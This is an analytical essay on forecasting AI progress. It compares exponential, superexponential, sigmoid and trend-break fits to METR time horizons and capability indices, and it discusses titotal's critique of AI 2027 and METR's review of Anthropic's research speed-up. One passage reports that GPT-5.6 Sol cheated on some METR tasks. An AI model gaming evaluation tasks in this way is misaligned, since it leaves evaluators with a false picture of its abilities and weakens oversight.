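The current doubling time also matters, because the wait for an infinite horizon is proportional to it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. With $d$ at 0.92, this means the simple series above reaches infinity in 50 to 56 months instead of 69. The same update, which also incorporated newly tested models, moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

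By August 2026 the forecasters preferred a different indicator. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. The forecasters see two weaknesses in the time horizon. It is unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how far the trend should steepen. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that it would be 20 for an automated coder, and that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The forecasters expect some steepening here too, but it moves the date much less because so few doublings remain. Their measurements of uplift are poor, however, and rely partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate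 how much AI helps them.

### titotal's critique and the reply

titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 model in June 2025. One objection was that the date of the infinite horizon, $T/(1-d)$, does not depend on the starting horizon at all. Starting from a nanosecond and aiming for a trillion years would still give a date before the end of 2029. A Reddit user tried something similar in the full model, replacing the 15-minute starting horizon with 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

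The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because they think the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, not on the date. This does answer the objection. Fifteen nanoseconds is almost 36 doublings below 15 minutes, so with $d$ at 0.9 the first doubling would take about 16 years instead of 4.5 months, and the horizon would become infinite after about 163 years. But the reply also commits them to the claim that past doublings were slower when horizons were shorter, and by a definite ratio.

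titotal had tested the model on the past, and its superexponential curve missed METR's earlier measurements badly. The authors traced much of this to a bug in the part of the code that estimates how far AI speeds up research. Once they fixed it, the curve fitted much better. They called this partly luck, since they had not run the test before publishing. Fixing the bug alone delayed the superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections and improvements together moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

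Another objection was that METR's data could not single out this curve. titotal fitted two superexponential curves with three parameters each, and they matched the measurements about equally well. One reached infinity before 2030, when the other gave a horizon of only a few months. The original model had also fixed the speed-up at exactly 10% per doubling, with no allowance for uncertainty, although few other parameters affected the result as much. (Lifland had added a range of values by the time the critique came out.)

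The authors accepted that many curves fit the data, but they now found the conceptual arguments for superexponential growth more convincing and concluded that their 45% weight on it had been too low. Before anyone relied on such a model, titotal wanted either strong theory or a good match with data. The authors answered that the alternative to a model is intuition alone.

titotal has the better case on the choice of $d$. The argument from infinite horizons supports some steepening eventually, but it gives no value for $d$. Lifland tried to estimate the relative difficulty of different doublings without first seeing what the estimates implied for the curve. The estimates suggested that the model's curve steepens too much at short horizons compared with long ones. The group kept the curve because it found no equally simple one that matched better. The value of 0.92 is therefore a considered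 guess, chosen partly because much lower values fit the past badly.

### What the measurements since then show

METR's later measurements are compatible with both the AI 2027 curve and an exponential. Suppose the 50% horizon starts at one hour in February 2025 and first doubles in 4.5 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon reaches 63 hours in November 2026. If the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, it reaches 25 hours. The best models were at about 40 hours, which is roughly midway between the two projections when measured in doublings. Both projections are within METR's usual error of a factor of two.

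The curves will be much easier to tell apart a year later, in November 2027. That month the steepening one reaches about 6,000 hours (three working years) and the exponential reaches about 160 hours (roughly one working month).

The complete AI 2027 model was less accurate because it added large research speed-ups to the steepening trend. In titotal's reconstruction, Jurkovic's median settings gave an 80% horizon of a month and a half by mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about one hour in February 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress across many measures was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they revised this to about 75% in July.

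titotal was also too quick to favour METR's forecast. Around the start of 2026, titotal commented that METR's exponential had held up for nearly a year and that AI 2027's superexponential had not. Progress has since been much faster than METR's seven-month forecast, though slower than AI 2027's.

Steepening would be hard to confirm even if it had begun, because the measurements are least reliable where a steepening curve separates from an exponential. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks in June 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The lowest is consistent with an exponential that doubles every 4.5 months, while the highest would look like growth toward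 an infinite horizon.

Comparing indicators offers a better test. The AI Futures team expects the time horizon to steepen relative to effective compute because of how METR defines it, but does not expect this of Epoch AI's index, ECI. If successive doublings of the time horizon are getting easier, each should take fewer ECI points than the one before. A general speed-up in AI progress would instead make both indicators rise faster. In December 2025, Kokotajlo argued against reading the recent speed-up in the time horizon as the start of a superexponential trend, because other benchmarks had sped up too.

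A rough version of the test starts from Epoch AI's original figure of about 5 ECI points per doubling of the horizon. The horizon has doubled about three and a half times since GPT-5, so a doubling should now take about 3.7 points if $d$ is 0.92 and still take 5 if $d$ is 1. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts ECI growth at 15 points a year, which is 4.5 points per doubling at the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports. This lies between the two predictions, and the inputs are too approximate to favour either.

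The group's forecasts have recently become much earlier for a different reason. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect an AI that can replace a company's best human researchers in 2027, after METR estimated that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. Such a speed-up would steepen the trend in calendar time even if every doubling stayed equally hard.

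### A singularity date borrowed from physics

A post on the forum LessWrong took a more direct approach soon after METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025. In condensed-matter physics, some quantities grow without limit as a material approaches a phase transition, and they do so according to a power law. The author suggested that the time horizon might approach a technological singularity in the same way:

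$$H = C(t_S - t)^{-q}$$

Here $t_S$ is the date on which the horizon becomes infinite, $C$ sets the scale, and $q$ is what physicists call a critical exponent. The post omits the exponent's minus sign, without which the horizon would shrink to zero. This curve belongs to the same family as AI 2027's. With $q$ equal to 1, 2 or 3, each doubling takes 50%, 71% or 79% as long as the one before, so all three versions steepen much faster than the AI 2027 curve.

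The author fixed $q$ and fitted $C$ and $t_S$ to METR's data. With $q$ at 1, the error appeared to be a third of the exponential fit's, and with $q$ at 3, the curve followed both the earliest and latest points well. The post therefore seemed to show that the data already favoured a singularity within 15 months.

A reader then found that the comparison was invalid because the author had fitted the power law to the horizons in hours but the exponential to their logarithms, and had compared the errors in hours. The reader refitted the exponential in hours by the same procedure and got a total error of 0.107, lower than the 0.141 for the power law with $q$ at 2. Both curves had two free parameters. The author acknowledged the mistake at the top of the post.

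All three singularity dates have now passed. The table compares them with METR's measurements and with the reader's corrected exponential, which doubles every 4.5 months.

| $q$ | Predicted date of infinite horizon | Corrected exponential on that date | Measured frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | 3.6 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 8.9 hours | at least 16 hours |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 23.5 hours | about 40 hours |

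*Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* discusses the measurement closest to the first date, for a model released later that November. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update five days after the third date. The corrected exponential was too low each time, by a growing margin, but it was off by a factor of less than two while the power law predicted an infinite time horizon.

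These failures rule out the three fitted curves, but not steepening in general. The dates depended heavily on $q$, and the choice of $q$ had little basis in the data. Each increase of 1 in $q$ moved the singularity about six months later, with $q = 4$ giving May 2027 and $q = 5$ giving December 2027. The fit kept improving until $q$ reached 40. At that value, each doubling takes only 1.7% less time than the last, so the curve is almost exponential. Extending the six-month steps to $q = 40$ would put the singularity around 2046.

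The author had excluded values of $q$ above 3 because critical exponents in physics are usually close to 1, and on the assumption that an AI able to do month-long tasks would be able to do tasks of any length within a few months. The post attributed the idea behind this assumption to Jurkovic, who replied in the comments that this was a misreading. Without the limit on $q$, the same data and method allow a singularity anywhere from late 2025 to the 2040s.

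## The case for a trend that levels off

Exponential growth eventually slows because something it depends on runs out. An epidemic slows when few people are left to infect. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) describes a similar pattern in the airspeed record. Three or four generations of engine, from propellers to ramjets, each improved quickly and then reached a limit. Ramjets reached theirs at about 3,500 km/h, and the record still stands because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

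The closer a ceiling is to the threshold, the more it delays the forecast. The table shows how long a sigmoid with different ceilings takes to reach a time horizon of one working month (167 hours), starting from the November 2026 frontier of 40 hours, doubling every 3.6 months.

| Ceiling on the horizon | Months to 167 hours |
|---|---|
| None (exponential) | 7.4 |
| 1,000 hours | 7.8 |
| 400 hours | 8.7 |
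| 200 hours | 12.5 |
| 170 hours | 21 |
| Below 167 hours | never |

A ceiling of 400 hours, about 2.4 times the threshold, delays the date by less than six weeks. A forecaster who expects levelling off to matter therefore needs an estimate of the ceiling.

### A sigmoid fitted to METR's frontier models

Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried to find one in METR's data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the time horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted

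$$h = \gamma \cdot \sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $d$ is the release date and $\gamma$ is the ceiling. The fit put the inflection point, where the curve is steepest, at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published. The fit was meant to show that a curve that levels off matches the data about as well as an exponential does. The paper offered the curve as an alternative hypothesis, not a forecast, and also called continued exponential growth plausible.

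Later measurements can still test the curve. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the ceiling is twice the horizon on that date. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for the frontier models on either side of that date as 92 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July. Interpolating between them gives a horizon of about 103 minutes on 6 June, which puts the ceiling at about 3.4 hours.

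METR had already measured a horizon above that ceiling on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, when it added Claude Opus 4.5 to its results at 4.8 hours on the same suite of tasks. That measurement was weak evidence by itself, because its 95% interval on the enlarged suite starts at 2.8 hours, below the ceiling. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with an interval that starts at 5.3 hours, according to Cotra. By November the frontier was at about 40 hours, nearly 12 times the ceiling.

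The change of suite can't explain this. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on METR's enlarged suite, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives only 5.3 hours. The largest systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered was a factor of 2.3. Even if an error of that size affected only the newest models, the November frontier would still be 17 hours. Alexander ranks the paper first among forecasts that called an S-curve too early, ahead of official projections for solar power and birth rates.

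### Why the ceiling is hard to estimate

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR argues that without evidence of levelling off, "it is essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". METR also notes that the left side of an S-curve barely constrains its ceiling. Ge and colleagues describe METR's argument differently, saying that METR fitted a sigmoid and found an inflection far in the future.

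A short calculation shows how little the left side reveals. Take a sigmoid with ceiling $L$ and the exponential it resembles at the start. When the sigmoid has reached the value $y$, the ratio between the two is

$$\frac{\text{sigmoid}}{\text{exponential}} = 1 - \frac{y}{L}$$

At a tenth of its ceiling, the sigmoid is only 10% below the exponential. At the inflection point, it is 50% below, a factor of two. Growth could therefore get halfway to its ceiling before the gap was as large as METR's usual error in measuring a single model.

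The inflection in Ge and colleagues' curve falls within the data, so the curve is not fitted only to points before the inflection. But only three of the 15 models (Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) came out after it, so the estimated ceiling depended mostly on those three. Results from models released in 2026 contradicted that estimate.

### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that gives a reason for levelling off. It treats a system's time horizon as the product of two technologies:

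$$h = \gamma_1 B(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2 R(d)\bigr)$$

$B$ is the ability of the base language model. $R$ is the contribution of training the model to reason through a problem step by step before it answers, and it is zero for models without such training. $B$ and $R$ each follow a sigmoid in the release date. The two multiply because reasoning adds more to a stronger base model.

The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base models improved exponentially until making them bigger became too expensive. Reasoning, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024, then kept growth going. When reasoning also flattens, growth will stop unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives. Extending METR's straight line amounts to predicting that such breakthroughs will keep coming. Ge and colleagues accept that breakthroughs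 have been common over the past decade but see no guarantee that this will continue.

They compared the curves by mean squared error in the horizon. The errors are evidently in square minutes, since errors this large in hours would exceed every horizon in the data. The last column shows the square root of each error, which is the size of a typical miss.

| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
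|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sigmoid | Error in the horizon | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Product of base and reasoning, sigmoids | Probability of the observed passes and fails | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Error in the log of the horizon | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Product, flexible splines | Probability of the observed passes and fails | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Product, exponentials | Probability of the observed passes and fails | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

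The simple sigmoid has the lowest error, but it is the only curve that was fitted to minimise this measure of error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and the bottom row shows how unfair it is. With $\gamma_2$ set to zero, the product of exponentials becomes a single exponential like METR's, so it could never fit worse than METR's if both were fitted to minimise the same measure. Here its error is more than eight times as large as the single exponential's. The table is therefore weak evidence about which shape is right.

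They also list other limits. They tested every curve on the same data they had fitted it to, and their product model has more parameters than METR's line. They had no independent evidence that the technologies' effects multiply, and they modeled only base ability and reasoning, leaving out other factors such as better data and new network designs.

### The theorem on staggered S-curves

Ge and colleagues back up the product model with a theorem about a simpler case. Suppose that capability is the product of $k$ technologies, each following the same sigmoid, with inflections evenly spaced at least 2 time units apart:

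$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha), \qquad \alpha \ge 2$$

They prove bounds on $f$ for three periods. Before time zero, it grows in proportion to $e^{kx}$, an ordinary exponential. Between time zero and the last inflection at $k\alpha$, it is roughly

$$f(x) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2\right)$$

After the last inflection it lies between 1/4 and its ceiling of 1, so it can grow by at most another factor of four. Rapid growth can therefore continue long after the earliest technologies have flattened, and ends when the last one flattens.

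The growth rate makes this easier to see. Differentiating the logarithm of $f$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dx}\log f = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(1 - \sigma(x - i\alpha)\bigr)$$

Each term is close to 1 before that technology's inflection and close to 0 afterwards, so the growth rate is roughly the number of technologies still improving. With three technologies whose inflections fall at times 4, 8 and 12, the doubling time is 0.24 at time 2, 0.35 at time 6, 0.69 at time 10 and 5.7 at time 14. A forecaster with noisy data could easily fit a straight line to the logarithm of the earlier values and get little warning that growth was about to stop.

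The same formula also counts against the theorem as a description of AI progress so far. Every term in the sum falls over time, so the doubling time can only lengthen, but METR's doubling time shortened from about seven months to about four. Ge and colleagues' fitted model can produce a speed-up because its "1 +" lets reasoning start from nothing and then grow rapidly, but the theorem doesn't cover that version.

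### Testing the June 2026 inflection

Ge and colleagues published the June 2026 inflection date four months in advance, which makes it a better test than a date in the past. On that date, $R$ is at half its maximum, so the rest of its growth can at most double the horizon. $B$ is already past its own inflection, so it can also at most double. The ceiling is therefore at most four times the horizon on 6 June 2026, and only about twice that horizon if base ability has nearly flattened by then.

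Their projection stays close to METR's long-run exponential until about 3 July 2026. Doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour gives about 4.6 hours on 6 June, which puts the ceiling at 18 hours or less. Adding 55% to allow for METR's change of suite raises the ceiling to 28 hours. The best models reached about 40 hours in November, so the projection was too low. METR's seven-month exponential was also far too low, at 8 hours, but a curve that flattened from July onwards would have been lower still.

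The model could have been right about the date even if it was wrong about the level, and a few measurements are weak evidence of a slowdown. The horizon grew 3.3-fold in the six months from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, and then took up to nine and a half months to grow 3.3-fold again. However, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide that its true horizon could easily have been low enough to remove the difference. Faisal reports that METR's new suite shows no break in the exponential trend. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only frontier model METR tested in June itself, but it cheated, so METR has no robust figure for it.

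The best evidence for a slowdown since June is Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon fell behind METR's trend. But Naam compares the horizon with an extrapolation, which doesn't show that growth on OpenAI's tasks was any faster before June. Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities relevant to AI research as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure", so an inflection could have gone undetected.

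Without a good model of what drives progress, a forecaster can fall back on a rule of thumb that Alexander recommends, Lindy's law. It holds that a process about which nothing else is known will probably last about as long again as it already has. Under one common way of making this precise, a trend that has lasted $t$ years has a chance of

$$\frac{s}{t + s}$$

of ending within the next $s$ years. Counting from 2019, Alexander gets seven more years as the median and a 22% chance that the trend ends within two. The answer depends on when the clock starts, though. Alexander's rule uses the time since the trend last changed shape, and METR's trend sped up around 2024. Starting the clock then, the chance of another change within two years is about 42%, and that change could be a further speed-up.

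### When the test runs out before the ability does

An indicator can level off while capability keeps growing. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to computer science, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, but only to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. While MMLU scores were flattening, the frontier time horizon grew from about four minutes with GPT-4 to about three hours with GPT-5.

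Forecasters can use harder tests to distinguish a ceiling on a test's scores from a ceiling on capability. If only the old test has reached its ceiling, scores on a new one will keep rising. A ceiling on capability would also limit scores on new tests, even those with room for improvement. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, which Lee describes as MMLU's harder successor, rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% in April 2026.

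Although the time horizon has no maximum, every task suite has a longest task. In April 2026, the longest tasks in METR's suite took people about 30 hours. As models approached that length, the confidence interval widened instead of the score flattening. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could move the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours. The remedy is to add longer tasks, and Faisal reports that METR's November suite adds some with far longer estimated human times. But timing people on such tasks is expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Without enough tasks of that length, a real plateau at 50 hours is hard to distinguish from continued doubling.

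### S-curves for percentage scores

Percentage scores have to flatten at or below 100%, so a sigmoid is a natural choice for them. Fitting one to percentage scores also avoids most of the problems that arise with the time horizon, because the forecaster knows roughly where the ceiling is and has to estimate only the date and steepness of the rise.

An early example is Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). Finnveden rescaled benchmark results for eight models of different sizes from the GPT-3 study so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant a perfect score, then plotted them against how badly each model predicted text. Finnveden expected models to start at the level of guessing, improve quickly as they learned useful tricks, and then approach the maximum slowly.

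Finnveden fixed the sigmoids' inflection point at 50% because the data had too few points beyond any inflection to estimate it. The post also gives straight-line fits for comparison. Finnveden preferred the sigmoids as a median guess but thought they were more likely to be too low than too high. The straight lines would probably be too optimistic above 90%. On arithmetic and unscrambling words, scores stayed flat for the smaller models and then rose very fast, which neither curve would have predicted from the early points.

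Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* later found an S-shaped relation between the scale of models and their overall scores on MMLU and another large benchmark, BIG-Bench. In Epoch AI's tests on past data, the method predicted overall scores moderately well and scores on individual tasks less well.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted benchmark scores from release dates in two steps. They first fitted a straight line to the Elo ratings of frontier models against release date. These ratings come from a website where users choose the better of two models' answers, and they have no maximum. The second step used a sigmoid to convert each rating into a benchmark score. In tests on past frontier models, this method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a sigmoid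 fitted directly to release dates.

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best AI systems would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, by January 2026. The forecast was a little high. The best score in August 2025 was about 75%, according to a commenter on tdo's post, who noted that AI 2027's forecast required 85% by the end of that month. In November, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, six points below the January forecast. Pimpale and colleagues expected 90% around March 2026. On a sigmoid through their two forecasts, six points at that level is about three months of progress.

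The choice of data affected their dates far more than this. The 87% forecast used the best published results, for which developers had often built elaborate software around the model. Pimpale and colleagues got 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with their own simple set-up, compared with 62% for the best published system using that model. Fitting only their own results lowered the January 2026 forecast to 54% and delayed the predicted date for reaching 90% by nearly two years, to January 2028.

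The forecasters had to choose a ceiling for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, because its scores can exceed the human expert level of 1. They set it at 1.67, based on the benchmark creators' estimate of the best achievable results. Their central forecast had AI matching the experts around December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, with scores for only eight models.

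## The case for separate trends before and after a break

Fitting an exponential, steepening or sigmoid curve assumes that past progress was one continuous process. A forecaster who sees a *trend break* thinks the process changed on some date. On this view, measurements from before that date reflect a way of building AI that developers no longer use, so only the later ones should set the slope of the forecast. The drawback is that the later period is short and contains few models.

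Forecasters argue over two break dates. One is in 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models. The other is in late 2025, when Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast as before.

### Eight curves on four indicators

The fullest test of the 2024 break is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four indicators: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML V2, a newer version of the set of unusual machine-learning problems.

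| Curve | Formula | Meaning for the time horizon in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | $y = a + bt$ | One exponential |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Two unconnected exponentials |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break | One exponential, or two |
| Log-augmented linear | $y = a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Slight steepening |
| Quadratic | $y = a + bt + ct^2$ | Steady steepening |
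| Power law | $y = a + b(t + t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | Steepening at a rate set by $p$ |
| Exponential | $y = a + be^{ct}$ | Double exponential |
| Hyperbolic | $y = a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Infinite at a finite date |

To compare the curves, Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the models available by an early date (June 2024 for ECI, January 2024 for the time horizon), predicted the scores of later models, and recorded the root mean square error, a measure of the typical miss. It then added the next model to the data, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this until the end of the record. Epoch AI measured the errors for several lengths of forecast and chose six months as the main one, because much longer forecasts would have used up the short record. Fitting noise doesn't improve a flexible curve's results on this test, because the noise in later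 models is different.

On three of the four indicators, fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The result held under four ways of preparing the data. One used only models that set a record on release, another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other two filled in daily values so that a busier release schedule wouldn't look like faster progress.

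The evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for separate trends before and after a break. Epoch AI tested how stable each ranking was by dropping one model, or a tenth of the record, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials. Several steepening curves also did well on each indicator, so the study can't establish a precise growth rate. The term "reasoning" also covers several changes that arrived within a few months of each other, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power used for each answer.

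The split is also useful only after a break, because the forecaster has to know that a new kind of model exists. Nobody could have drawn the reasoning line before September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview. A forecaster who started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 ECI points in June 2024 and added 6 points a year would have expected about 133 by mid-December. OpenAI's o1 then scored 142.7, about 10 points above that forecast, which is more than a year and a half of progress at the old rate.

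### A bend or a jump

Epoch AI fitted two lines, which had to meet at the break, to the 17 models that set an ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. The slope was 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and 15.5 afterwards, a speed-up of 1.85 times. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. A later Epoch AI update found a larger change, with the ECI frontier rising 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models.

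That whole interval comes before the first reasoning model. The rule that the lines must meet can explain this. In September 2024, o1-mini scored 136.6 and the best new non-reasoning model, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 132.7. The gap is about 4 points, and the reasoning line rises 8 points a year faster than the non-reasoning line, so the two lines cross half a year earlier, in March 2024. A fit that doesn't allow a jump has to start rising faster at about that point, before any reasoning model was available.

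A jump changes only the level, so at 14 points a year, a 4-point jump brings the date of every later threshold forward by about three and a half months. A change of slope can matter far more. Gaining 20 points (the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5) takes 40 months at 6 points a year but 17 months at 14 points a year.

### The indicator without a break

WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on the benchmark's conditions, in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no access to outside tools. The other three indicators consist largely of programming and mathematics, which are natural targets for that kind of training because a computer can check the answers automatically.

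The right slope therefore depends on whether the milestone resembles the work that developers train for. The steeper line is a reasonable choice for a milestone such as fixing most software bugs without help. If the milestone depends on hard-to-check work, such as setting a company's strategy, a forecaster who uses the ECI slope assumes that the speed-up carried over to that work. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown slowly on tasks from its own staff, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

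WeirdML is only weak evidence that progress in some abilities did not speed up, though. It has about one year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to estimate the earlier slope precisely enough to detect a moderate change. Epoch AI wants to add benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics, but few have results for models from both before and after the break.

### A second break at Anthropic

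The evidence for a break in late 2025 comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

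The indicator is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of ECI. According to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores link it to Epoch AI's public data, so values on the two scales are not directly comparable. To detect a speed-up, Anthropic fits two line segments to AECI over time and calculates the *slope ratio*, which is the later slope divided by the earlier one.

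METR's main estimate is that the new slope is 1.9 times the old one. The refits of METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) give a new slope of about 29 points a year, which implies an old slope of about 15. The table shows how long it takes to close a 20-point gap at each of METR's estimates of this ratio, with the old slope held fixed.

| Slope ratio | Source of the figure | Months to gain 20 points |
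|---|---|---|
| 1 | No break | 15.7 |
| 1.1 | Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 14.3 |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 11.2 |
| 1.5 | Bottom of the 95% interval | 10.5 |
| 1.9 | Main estimate | 8.3 |
| 2.8 | Top of the 95% interval | 5.6 |
| 2.9 | Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 5.4 |

The 95% interval reflects the noise in a small number of scores, with the method held fixed. When METR changes the method, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. One such choice is whether to count unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate was about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document and that recent internal models raised it to about 1.9.

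The figure of 1.4 measures something different because it includes every developer's models, not just Anthropic's. On the public ECI, Anthropic's best model was 5.6 points behind OpenAI's in August 2025 and slightly ahead by June 2026. A line through every developer's models mostly leaves out this catching up, which a line through Anthropic's models alone includes.

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, in which case part of the measured speed-up is a correction and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The other developers' scores would then be too high for the period when they led, so a line fitted to all developers would start too high and show too small a speed-up once Anthropic took the lead.

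The slope ratio also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy has a threshold that applies when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. A ratio of 2 lies inside METR's interval, so the AECI data alone can't show whether Anthropic has crossed this threshold. METR's evaluators thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress.

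### One unusually large model

Part of the speed-up may be a one-time jump. In spring 2026, Anthropic fitted a line through eight of its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a slope of 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, which reportedly belongs to a new and larger class of models, scored 5.8 points above that line, about five months earlier than the line predicted. Claude Opus 4.7 came out later and was only 1 point above the line, within the margin of error. If Mythos Preview was better mainly because it was bigger, the forecaster should raise the level once and keep the old slope.

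A fit with two connected pieces would misread such a jump as a faster trend. Suppose that progress continued at 15 points a year throughout, apart from a single 6-point jump six months after October 2025. With a year of evenly spaced models after the break and the earlier line held fixed, the best-fitting later slope is

$$15 + 6 \times \frac{\int_{0.5}^{1} t\,dt}{\int_0^1 t^2\,dt} = 15 + 6 \times \frac{0.375}{0.333} \approx 21.8$$

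This gives a slope ratio of 1.45 even though the underlying rate never changed. After two years of data, the ratio would fall to about 1.3, because the jump would account for a smaller share of the total gain.

A jump of this size is too small to produce METR's 1.9 alone. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos Preview fits the chart well if the slope also rises, to 1.63 times its earlier value. Delaying the change of slope by ten weeks, to give researchers time to use the new model, raises this ratio to 1.69. Anthropic's Opus models alone gain nearly 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. These rates can't both last, since the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suspects that the Opus models are catching up partly by learning from Mythos.

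Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at released models could have argued for a one-time jump with no change in rate, but thinks the internal models rule this out. Newer releases also suggest a faster rate. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162.5 on Epoch AI's public index. A commenter on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, from November, scores 173 on the same index. That is a gain of about 25 points a year after the supposed jump, nearly twice Anthropic's earlier rate. Fable 5.2 could be another jump, but regular jumps are hard to distinguish from a steeper trend.

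### Whether AI assistance caused it

METR attributes most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, to AI's help with research, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

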